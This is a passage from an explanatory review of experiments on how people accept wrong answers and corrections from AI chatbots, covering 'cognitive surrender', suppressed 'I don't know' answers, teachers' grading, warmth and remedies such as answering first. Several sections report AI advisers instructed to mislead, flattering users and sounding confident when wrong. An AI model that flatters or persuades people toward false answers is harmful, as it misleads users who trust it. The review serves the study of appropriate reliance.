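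Suppose participants open the chat 100 times and the chatbot gives a wrong answer each time. If they are as good at the puzzles as the people who worked alone, they would have solved about 46 without help and got 54 wrong. Nearly all of those 54 answers would probably have been the tempting one, since Shaw says that people who take this test generally give either that answer or the right one. In the experiment, participants followed the chatbot about 80 times in 100. In 54 of those cases they would have given the same answer anyway, and in the other 26 they would have been right without it. The chatbot therefore misled them in 26 of the 46 cases they would have solved alone, or about 56%.

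The same arithmetic suggests that when the chatbot was right, it prevented about 87% of the mistakes participants would otherwise have made. The 87% and 56% figures differ by 31 points, while the raw follow rates differ by only 13. Participants were therefore probably better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the raw rates suggest, though still not good at it.

These estimates assume that people who opened the chat were typical. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm because Shaw and Nave assigned the groups at random, so the comparison does not depend on who opened the chat. This 14.3-point fall is an average over all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people used it, close to the 26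 in the example.

Nave also puts more weight on this fall than on the follow rate. He told The Capitol Forum that the key finding is that people do worse with a wrong AI than they would with none, and the second is that they become more confident. A shared intuition can explain why many people agree with the chatbot, but not why they do worse than people working alone.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

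Shaw and Nave then tested whether circumstances change the pattern. The 485 participants in Study 2 could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, placed at random, which served as a baseline. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

The time limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often. Participants who opened the chat followed them 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one. They followed right answers less often under the limit (67.4%, compared with 80.3% without it), perhaps because some ran out of time, which was scored as an incorrect response.

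Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI protects people from the effects of time pressure. An accurate chatbot clearly helped people who were short of time, but there is little evidence that it made the time limit itself less harmful. When the chatbot was right, participants who used the chat at least twice scored about 9 points lower under the time limit, falling from 80.0% to 71.3%, while those who used it at most once lost more than 17 points. But participants chose how often to use the chat, and the frequent users may have differed in other ways. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments and counted every puzzle, whether or not the participant opened the chat, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with an accurate one.

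In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents for each right answer, along with entry into a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither payment nor feedback. Among people who opened the chat, those with payment and feedback rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%, so they were not simply more suspicious of everything. Their discrimination, the gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers, was about 35 points, while the others' was about 8.

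Payment and feedback may be a weaker remedy for surrender than they appear, because they also improved people's answers when they had no AI. Without AI, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 42.4% to 64.2%, so the share of wrong answers fell by about 22 percentage points. The rate of following the chatbot's wrong answers fell by about the same amount. Participants may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had solved more of the puzzles themselves, and not because they had learned to examine what the chatbot told them.

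Payment and feedback also did not reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot. Without them, people solved 30.7% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, about 12 points below their score without AI. With them, people solved 45.5%, about 19 points below their score without AI. Each person answered only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between 12 and 19 could be chance. Shaw and Nave describe the effect of payment and feedback as a reactivation of System 2, which seems right, but they cannot say which of the two caused it, because everyone in that group got both.

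### Whether it was a mistake to follow the chatbot

Following the chatbot was not necessarily foolish. Nobody had warned participants that it would be wrong half the time, and ChatGPT gives many right answers in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and Nave said in the call that it makes sense when the AI is right.

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time did little harm to people's accuracy on average. This table compares their accuracy with and without AI, combining the puzzles the chatbot got right with those it got wrong.

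| | Without AI | With AI available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 51.3% | +5.5 points |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 points |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 points |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 points |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 points |

Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot would have scored about 50%, slightly better than most groups managed alone. Only the people who received payment and feedback would have done worse by copying, because they could solve 64% of the puzzles themselves. As with corrections, whether deference helps depends on how often the user would have been wrong without it.

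The higher confidence also looks less alarming next to these averages. In Study 1, people's confidence was about 20 points above their accuracy without AI. With AI, both figures were higher, and the gap was about 26 points. If confidence ratings are comparable with percentages of right answers, access to the chatbot made people about 6 points more overconfident, and the rest of the 11.7-point rise in confidence matched a real improvement in accuracy. Study 3 is more worrying. People rated their confidence in each answer separately, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

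The strongest criticism of the participants is that the puzzles were easy to check. Adding 10p to £1.10 takes a few seconds and shows that the tempting answer is wrong. The student who accepts 1648 as the date of a treaty can't check it as quickly in her head. Yet participants in the first two experiments had little to gain from checking, since they earned no bonus for a right answer and nobody would act on a wrong one.

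Shaw and Nave designed Study 3 partly to separate ordinary deference from surrender. They reasoned that people who follow an AI because they think it is accurate should follow it less after seeing it make mistakes. People did follow it less, which suggests that much of their reliance on it was ordinary deference. Many still followed wrong answers, but each person had only six puzzles with AI, which gave a wrong answer on about three, and saw its mistakes only when they opened the chat. A sensible person might need more evidence than that to stop relying on a source they trust.

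Participants also decided when to consult the chatbot, which makes some comparisons unreliable. Shaw and Nave report that the more people used it, the more closely their accuracy tracked the chatbot's. But people who open the chat on every puzzle may be less able, less interested or in more of a hurry than people who never open it. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw defends making the chat optional, arguing that showing people a supposed AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to ask for one. He is right that this is closer to real use, but it means that only comparisons between randomly formed groups, or between puzzles on which the chatbot was randomly set to be right or wrong, can show the chatbot's effect.

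### What a wrong answer reveals about reasoning

Across all three experiments and a small online sample, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. Shaw and Nave took the trials in which someone had opened the chat and received a wrong answer, and sorted them by result:

- **Cognitive surrender (73.2%):** the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer.
- **Cognitive offloading (19.7%):** the person rejected it and gave the right answer.
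- **Failed override (7.1%):** the person rejected it but gave a different wrong answer.

These labels describe participants' answers, but the theory is about their reasoning. Three participants could all enter 10p for the price of the ball for different reasons. One might copy the chatbot without reading the puzzle, another might read the chatbot's explanation carefully and find it convincing, and a third might have already settled on 10p and opened the chat to make sure. Only the first clearly surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, but all three would count towards the 73.2%.

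The offloading label has the same weakness. A participant who ignores the chatbot and solves the puzzle alone counts as offloading, despite delegating nothing. Under the 30-second limit, the share of offloading fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, and Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure promotes surrender. But a trial counts as offloading only if the participant finds the right answer, and a time limit makes that harder even for people who distrust the chatbot. The classification also excludes every trial on which the chatbot was right, although someone who copies a right answer without checking it has surrendered just as much.

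The puzzles are a disputed measure of deliberation. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes sustained criticism of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including doubts that it captures people overriding an intuition in the moment. If a wrong answer is weak evidence that someone working alone failed to deliberate, it is even weaker evidence when an AI has just argued for that answer.

In focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. Some felt ashamed of relying on it instead of on their own knowledge. Their accounts suggest that people experience surrender, and that it is not only a pattern in test scores. Shaw told Dolan that users often slip into surrender without realising it, but these students had realised it, at least by the time they spoke. People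 can misremember how they reasoned, however, and a few focus groups cannot show how common the experience is.

Participants never recorded an answer before they opened the chat, so the chatbot was giving advice rather than correcting an answer. This is the most important gap for the study of corrections. Wrong corrections could do less harm than the wrong advice Shaw and Nave tested, since people in the witness-statement experiments resisted wrong assessments better when they judged first. Recording first answers would also show which participants had thought of 10p by themselves. Shaw now advises people who want to protect their skills to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it, so the AI's reply would be a correction whenever the two disagreed.

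Shaw and Nave repeated their basic result in their second and third experiments, but no other team appears to have published a direct replication or a formal critique. Shaw has announced a follow-up on how to resist cognitive surrender and plans field studies in medicine, law and education.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured only whether participants answered the puzzles correctly. They didn't include the option of not answering, which participants who were unsure might have preferred. In the closest independent work, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI changes the decision to answer at all.

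All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They could all leave a question blank or write that they did not know, and some could also ask an AI, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always answered incorrectly. The right answer for the ship is a sea monster or a griffin, but the AI's answers included a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Few people would have thought of these animals on their own, so this design largely avoids the problem of the tempting answer.

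In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without access to AI and 6% of the time with it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants and stored answers. In this replication, refusals fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

The second experiment also measured confidence. Among participants with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of right answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Because people reported believing the AI's answers, it is unlikely that they were typing them in merely to fill the box.

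In the last three experiments, the researchers offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing if they declined to answer. At those rates, answering pays only if the chance of being right is better than even. In the third experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payments at every question, but people with AI still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The averages imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. The basic payment for taking part was 30 pence.

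Payment made people more careful with the AI. In the third experiment, paid participants consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Payment made no difference to accuracy among people without AI, probably because extra effort can't help someone who never noticed the ship. The gain must therefore have come from how people used the AI. Shaw and Nave's third experiment could not separate this effect from that of trying harder in general, because extra effort helped on their puzzles with or without the chatbot. The result also shows that money can reduce reliance on AI without any feedback.

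Study 4, the fifth experiment, automatically displayed the AI's answer beside every question, as search engines now often do. Without payment, refusals fell from 35% to 1% and right answers from 27% to 7%. Participants could not choose whether to see the advice, so differences between people who ask for it and people who don't cannot explain the result. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on refusals, but none of the three experiments that tested this supported it. Payment raised refusals a little or not at all, and AI greatly reduced them with or without payment.

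The AI also kept people from giving right answers they would have reached on their own. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, a drop of about two-thirds. The share of right answers could not have fallen if the AI had only persuaded people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. The drop is similar to the 56% estimated for the puzzles, although the researchers again compared different groups of people and did not record anyone's first answer.

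The scoring may have hidden some of the harm. One of the stored "wrong" answers said that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, but the researchers accepted green as correct, so a participant who copied that answer would have been marked correct.

### Questions chosen because the AI got them wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI got wrong so that nobody could explain the results as sensible use of an accurate tool. The advice was bad, but whether it was sensible to follow depends on what participants knew at the time. They did not know that the researchers had picked these questions because the AI failed on them, and nobody told them when it was wrong. To them, a question about a popular film may have looked like one that a chatbot could answer. The film experiments therefore leave open whether people deferred unreasonably or reasonably trusted a source that happened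 to be wrong.

Because of the choice of questions, the fall in accuracy measures only the damage when the AI is nearly always wrong. Estimating the effect in ordinary use would require knowing how often the AI is wrong on the questions people really ask, and how much they gain when it is right. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, by contrast, was right half the time and improved most groups' average scores.

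Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusals would fall as far with an AI that is usually correct. Refusals probably would fall as far over a few questions without feedback, because participants could not easily tell such an AI from this one. But the fall would mean something different, because the answers participants accepted would usually be correct. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about the car a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right about the other films. For most of those questions, someone using one of these models would do better to accept its answer than to write "I don't know".

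## Why users accept corrections without checking

Suppose the nurse draws up the smaller dose without redoing her sum. She may trust chatbots in general, or believe they are better at arithmetic than she is. The reply may have been so confident and friendly that she saw no reason to doubt it. She may have been unsure of her own figure, or unwilling to take a minute to check it. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. She needs to see chatbots' mistakes if she trusts them too much, and a quicker way to check if checking takes too long.

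### High starting trust and missing feedback

People might be wary of an unfamiliar chatbot at first and come to trust it as it proves reliable. Or they might trust it from the start and become wary only when they catch it making mistakes. If the second account is right, users who never learn the correct answers will keep following an unreliable chatbot because they won't catch its mistakes.

Jones and colleagues tested this by telling some participants the correct answer after each conversation. In their first experiment, all 123 students got this feedback. An adviser that was always right persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth conversation, which was about a question the student felt unsure of, the always-wrong adviser's success rate rose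 to 61%. These students had just seen it make four mistakes in a row, and the instructions had told them to think critically because the adviser might be wrong.

In the third experiment, which compared conversations with one-line answers, some of the 420 students were randomly chosen to receive feedback. This table shows how many students gave up a right answer they were confident in when the adviser contradicted it at the end.

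| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback followed the good adviser much more than the bad one, but without feedback the adviser's record made no reliable difference. The last correction was always wrong, so every figure in the table is an over-acceptance rate. Averaged over the two advisers, students in conversation accepted that correction about as often with feedback (44%) as without (43%). Feedback made them trust the good adviser more and the bad one less, so they were more likely to accept the good adviser's first mistake. In ordinary use this is usually a good trade, since an adviser with a good record will probably be right again.

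Feedback taught students which adviser to believe, but not how to tell right corrections from wrong ones. The first experiment shows this more clearly, where the adviser argued for the right answer in about half of the final conversations. Even with feedback, it persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it only when they see errors. Some of what they call trust is probably the effect of the advisers' arguments. In the first conversation of the third experiment, before any feedback, the advisers persuaded between 61% and 74% of the students in the feedback groups who disagreed with them. One-line answers, which contain no argument, persuaded about 30%. The lower figure is a better guide to how much people trust an unfamiliar AI when they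 feel fairly sure of their own answer.

In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it on the final question. They thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as the true one, that someone had instructed the adviser to mislead them. The difference matters because a chatbot that makes an honest mistake about physics may still be right about history, whereas one instructed to mislead may be wrong about anything.

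The experiments lasted one session, and participants earned nothing for right answers. People who use AI for longer have more chances to catch its errors, but only if they eventually learn the right answer, as the student does when a teacher marks the date. The writer might never learn that an editor would have preferred the phrase he first wrote.

### Human advisers and the pull of the truth

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which all participants got feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's answer, participants ended with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Only the model was clearly more persuasive when it had a good record. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with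 the participant, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

The model argued better than the human advisers, so its greater influence doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust each other. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One person supported a true claim by writing that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Advisers who make errors like that may get little credit even when their answer is right. To separate the effect of trust from the effect of the argument, researchers would have to present identical messages as coming from either a person or an AI.

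If people judged the arguments for themselves, advisers should persuade more of them when arguing for the truth. Human advisers did, persuading 65% of people of true answers and 33% of false ones. The model persuaded 78% of people of true answers and 63% of false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and final conversations with AI from all four experiments and found that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the participant's confidence. It was about 1 point among people who were 50% sure of their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% sure, mostly because people who were right became harder to talk out of their answer as their confidence rose.

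This makes sense, because spotting a flaw in an argument about probability takes some knowledge of probability, and people who feel unsure often lack it. They are also the people most likely to ask a chatbot. But people who feel confident can also lack that knowledge. On these deliberately tricky questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### The ability people credit to an AI

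People may also defer because they think an AI is good at a particular task, or because they hold it responsible for the result. If so, the same judgement should carry more weight when it is labelled as an AI's than as a human's, at least on tasks where people think AI does better.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

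A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would be 3 points from the fair one. On average, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points away when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 14%. For the lenient grade, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

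The suggested grade itself mattered more than its label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, they moved only about halfway to the fair one, and they moved even less when the grade was lenient. Some may have had their own views about partial credit, but the list made the sum easy to work out. Most of the shortfall would have remained even if the AI label had made no difference.

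Goulas and colleagues argue that the label had an effect because teachers took a harsh AI grade as a sign of ability and responsibility, and therefore let it stand. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The teachers rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it.

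The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. They rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both the harsh and the lenient grade, although the gap was smaller for the harsh one. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, that could explain the extra deference only if teachers deferred more to graders they thought less able, which is the opposite of the proposed mechanism. The experiment is good evidence that the label changed how teachers responded to a harsh grade, but weak evidence about why.

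Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* has a misleading title, since the teachers reported less trust in the AI and deferred to it more than to humans only when its grading was harsh. In Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

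The teachers had not graded the work first, so they were receiving advice rather than a correction. But a correction, like the harsh grade, finds fault. If people treat fault-finding as a sign of competence, they would find a chatbot's corrections more credible than its praise, whether or not the corrections were right. Nobody has tested this with people whose own work the AI was criticising.

An AI label does not always make a message more persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that the labels left the messages' persuasive effect intact. Professionals can also defer too little to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as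 independent of their own information, which leads to double counting when the two overlap.

### Confident wording and long explanations

Listeners judge whether a speaker knows something partly by how confident the speaker sounds. According to research reviewed by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, confident people are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while people who hedge keep listeners' trust better. Confident speakers lose credibility only if somebody discovers the error. A chatbot user who gets no feedback on whether an answer was right is swayed by its confident wording and never has a reason to withdraw trust.

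Chatbots can sound confident whether or not they are right. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. The test is old and used a task that chatbots were bad at, so it is a poor guide to how often they err today. But it does show that users could tell little about a chatbot's accuracy from its tone.

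Fluency may have a similar effect. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues propose that people perceive a mind behind coherent language much as they see faces in clouds, and that knowing the speaker is a program may not stop them. They call this linguistic pareidolia. The idea comes from a review of earlier research, not an experiment on corrections. It also can't be the whole explanation, since people trust calculators without imagining that the machines understand arithmetic.

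Explanations give users something to check, but they can also make an answer look well supported to someone who checks nothing. *Is That Clear?* summarises earlier research which found that explanations can increase acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations, whereas links to sources can help people reject wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-acceptance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

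That condition holds for the nurse but not for the student. If the chatbot shows its working line by line, the nurse can find a misplaced decimal point faster than she can redo the calculation. If it adds a paragraph about the Thirty Years' War to the date 1648, the student has more to read but still no quick way to confirm the year.

In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. At least some of them must have read the explanations closely enough to notice. Better models may contradict themselves less often even when they are wrong, and their users would then lose this clue.

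### Flattery and warmth

A pleasant manner might lower people's guard or make disagreement feel rude. Jones and colleagues labelled what the AI advisers did in each conversation and looked for behaviours that were associated with persuasion. The odds of persuading someone were 1.8 times as high in conversations with flattery, after controlling for the other tactics. When the adviser's first message was flattering, the odds were about 2.5 times as high.

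The advisers did not flatter people at random, however. A participant who sounds friendly or half convinced may attract more praise and also be easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues tried to account for this using the participant's opening message, but a message does not reveal everything about its writer. Flattery is also clearly not necessary for persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most of the people it disagreed with.

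In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne randomly assigned 199 people to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, with half in each group. Participants saw six difficult multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answers, which were wrong half the time. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to discuss the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, click through to a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

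Yazan and colleagues report that warmth increased agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers but had no significant effect on agreement with its right ones. The figures do not support the conclusion that warmth makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table converts the results into odds ratios, so 2 means that the odds of agreeing with the chatbot doubled and 0.5 means that they halved. The last four rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

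| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm manner instead of neutral | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Participant trusts chatbots more | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Participant thinks the question is harder for a chatbot | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Participant visits more AI sources | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Participant visits more ordinary websites | 0.87 | 1.1 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance for right answers and narrowly reached it for wrong ones, so there is no good evidence that the two effects differ. In signal-detection terms, warmth seems to have lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer without changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Warmth made no significant difference to accuracy.

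The effect may be larger outside the experiment, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warm one. But these participants were receiving advice rather than corrections. A user might find a chatbot's cheerfulness irritating when it has just told her she is wrong.

### The cost of checking

Users rarely know how much effort a check would take or what loss it would prevent, so they have to judge by how hard the check looks and how likely they think the AI is to be wrong. They are therefore likely to check more when a check looks easy and when they have some reason to doubt the AI.

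Yazan and colleagues made checking easy, but many participants still didn't do it. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked. Checking was mostly a personal habit, though people were somewhat more likely to visit a website when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

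Prior trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who would check. With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of visiting an ordinary website were about a fifteenth as high. Participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just done. Those with high trust were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which is a poor test because the same system would be checking its own answer.

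People who skipped the web search lost little accuracy on these questions. Visiting more non-AI websites did not improve accuracy, probably because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict. For example, when asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity, the chatbot answered either Colombia, which was correct, or Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page ranks higher. Settling a question like that takes much longer than opening a search page. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions for which they consulted more of them than usual. People who seek second opinions may therefore be more accurate anyway, without the second opinions helping.

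People with little confidence in their own answer are easier to persuade. Among participants who got no feedback, Jones and colleagues' advisers persuaded 89% on questions where they felt unsure, and 44% on questions where they were confident and right. Some of this deference is sensible, but unsure people are often the least able to check a correction. The writer working in his second language has this problem whenever the chatbot marks a phrase as unidiomatic.

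People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, are slightly harder to persuade. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, each additional standard deviation in this trait lowered the chance of being persuaded by about 4 percentage points. Self-reported expertise in physics, logic or probability did not reliably protect participants, although it went with more accurate first answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully about an argument may matter more than knowledge of the field. However, few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so the result may not apply to specialists.

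### Making people think first

Designers have tried to interrupt automatic acceptance with cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. An AI program might require users to give their own answer before seeing its recommendation, delay the recommendation, or ask users why it could be wrong.

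The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). As *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes it, forcing functions reduced over-acceptance more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective designs. The reduction alone does not show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because they may also have accepted less of the right advice.

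Forcing functions also seem to help most when people already tend to think hard, and so have less need of them. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants with a high need for cognition liked forcing functions less than simple explanations but generally did better at the task than other participants. In *AI Watchdog*, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. A prompt to think may not help people who avoid thinking hard, because they can click past it.

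Answering before seeing the AI's answer has the best support of these remedies. *AI Watchdog* concludes that forcing functions, including this one, reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But Jones and colleagues' participants had all answered first, and the advisers still talked many of them out of right answers. Answering first can stop the AI's answer from shaping the user's initial judgement, but it gives less protection once the AI starts to argue. It also leaves the user with an answer to compare with the AI's, which makes it possible to tell right corrections from wrong ones but does not ensure that the user will.

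Compulsory delays are less promising because they give people time to check without giving them a reason to. Jones and colleagues allowed five minutes for each conversation, but in the first experiment people used an average of 1.2 minutes. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often, which also suggests that lack of time was not the main problem.

Prompts to reflect have mixed results. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research on prompts that made users read the material first, highlight parts of it or form their own view. It reports that such prompts may sometimes make automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors. Someone who has to justify every decision may soon type the same justification each time.

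### Warnings and stated uncertainty

An AI could tell users when to be careful. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on answers in which a model expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. If it hedges equally over both, people will accept fewer of both. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that their wording ranged from matching their accuracy perfectly to sounding more confident when they were less accurate, so hedging could help users of one model and mislead users of another.

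How a program displays uncertainty matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three displays in a large experiment:

- **Individual words or parts of words:** people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors.
- **Relations stated in the answer:** people were less confident in their own final answers, and clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches.
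- **The answer as a whole:** people were less confident in their own final answers.

The first display made people accept answers more readily, the opposite of what a designer would want. People seem to have relied on the second instead of checking. When the AI marks one claim as doubtful, a user may assume the unmarked ones are safe, even though the marks come from the system whose reliability is in question.

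General warnings have a modest effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that 93% of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. The bias result is encouraging, but noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than identifying which of its recommendations are errors. Jones and colleagues' participants had also read a warning, and it did not stop them from following a wrong adviser.

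Megalokonomou says in Monash University's announcement that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) have also registered an experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, that will compare grading with no AI, with an AI's suggested grade, and with the suggestion plus a short explanation.

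A remedy is most likely to help users tell right corrections from wrong ones if it gives them evidence about the particular correction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests that programs could detect and highlight inconsistencies in an AI's answer. Links to sources work similarly if the user opens them. The nurse's chatbot could show the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication on separate lines, so that she could compare each number with the chart. This would help her both accept a right correction and reject a wrong one, whereas a general warning gives her the same reason to doubt both.

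## What happens when users push back

If the nurse doubts the chatbot's smaller dose, the easiest thing she can do is say so. The chatbot will then either keep its figure or withdraw it. Its response helps her judge whether the correction was right only if the chatbot withdraws wrong figures more often than right ones.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose 80% of an AI's corrections are right and a user objects to all of them. The AI gives way to 50% of her objections when it was wrong and to 10% when it was right. Out of 1,000 corrections:

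| | Correction was right | Correction was wrong | Chance that it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives way | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| AI holds firm | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| All corrections | 800 | 200 | 80% |

If the AI gives way, the odds that its correction was right fall from 4:1 to 4:5 (multiplied by 10/50). If it holds firm, they rise to about 7:1 (multiplied by 90/50).

Objecting improves her accuracy only slightly. If she accepted every correction, she would be right 800 times. If she objects and then accepts the AI's final answer, she is right 820 times, assuming her own answer was right whenever the correction was wrong. She recovers 100 correct answers of her own but loses 80 good corrections.

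The student should not always return to her own answer when the chatbot gives way. If it is right about 95% of famous dates and responds to objections at the same rates, there is a 79% chance that its original answer was right. She should therefore keep the chatbot's correction, 1648, in her essay even if it apologises and agrees with her original answer, 1658.

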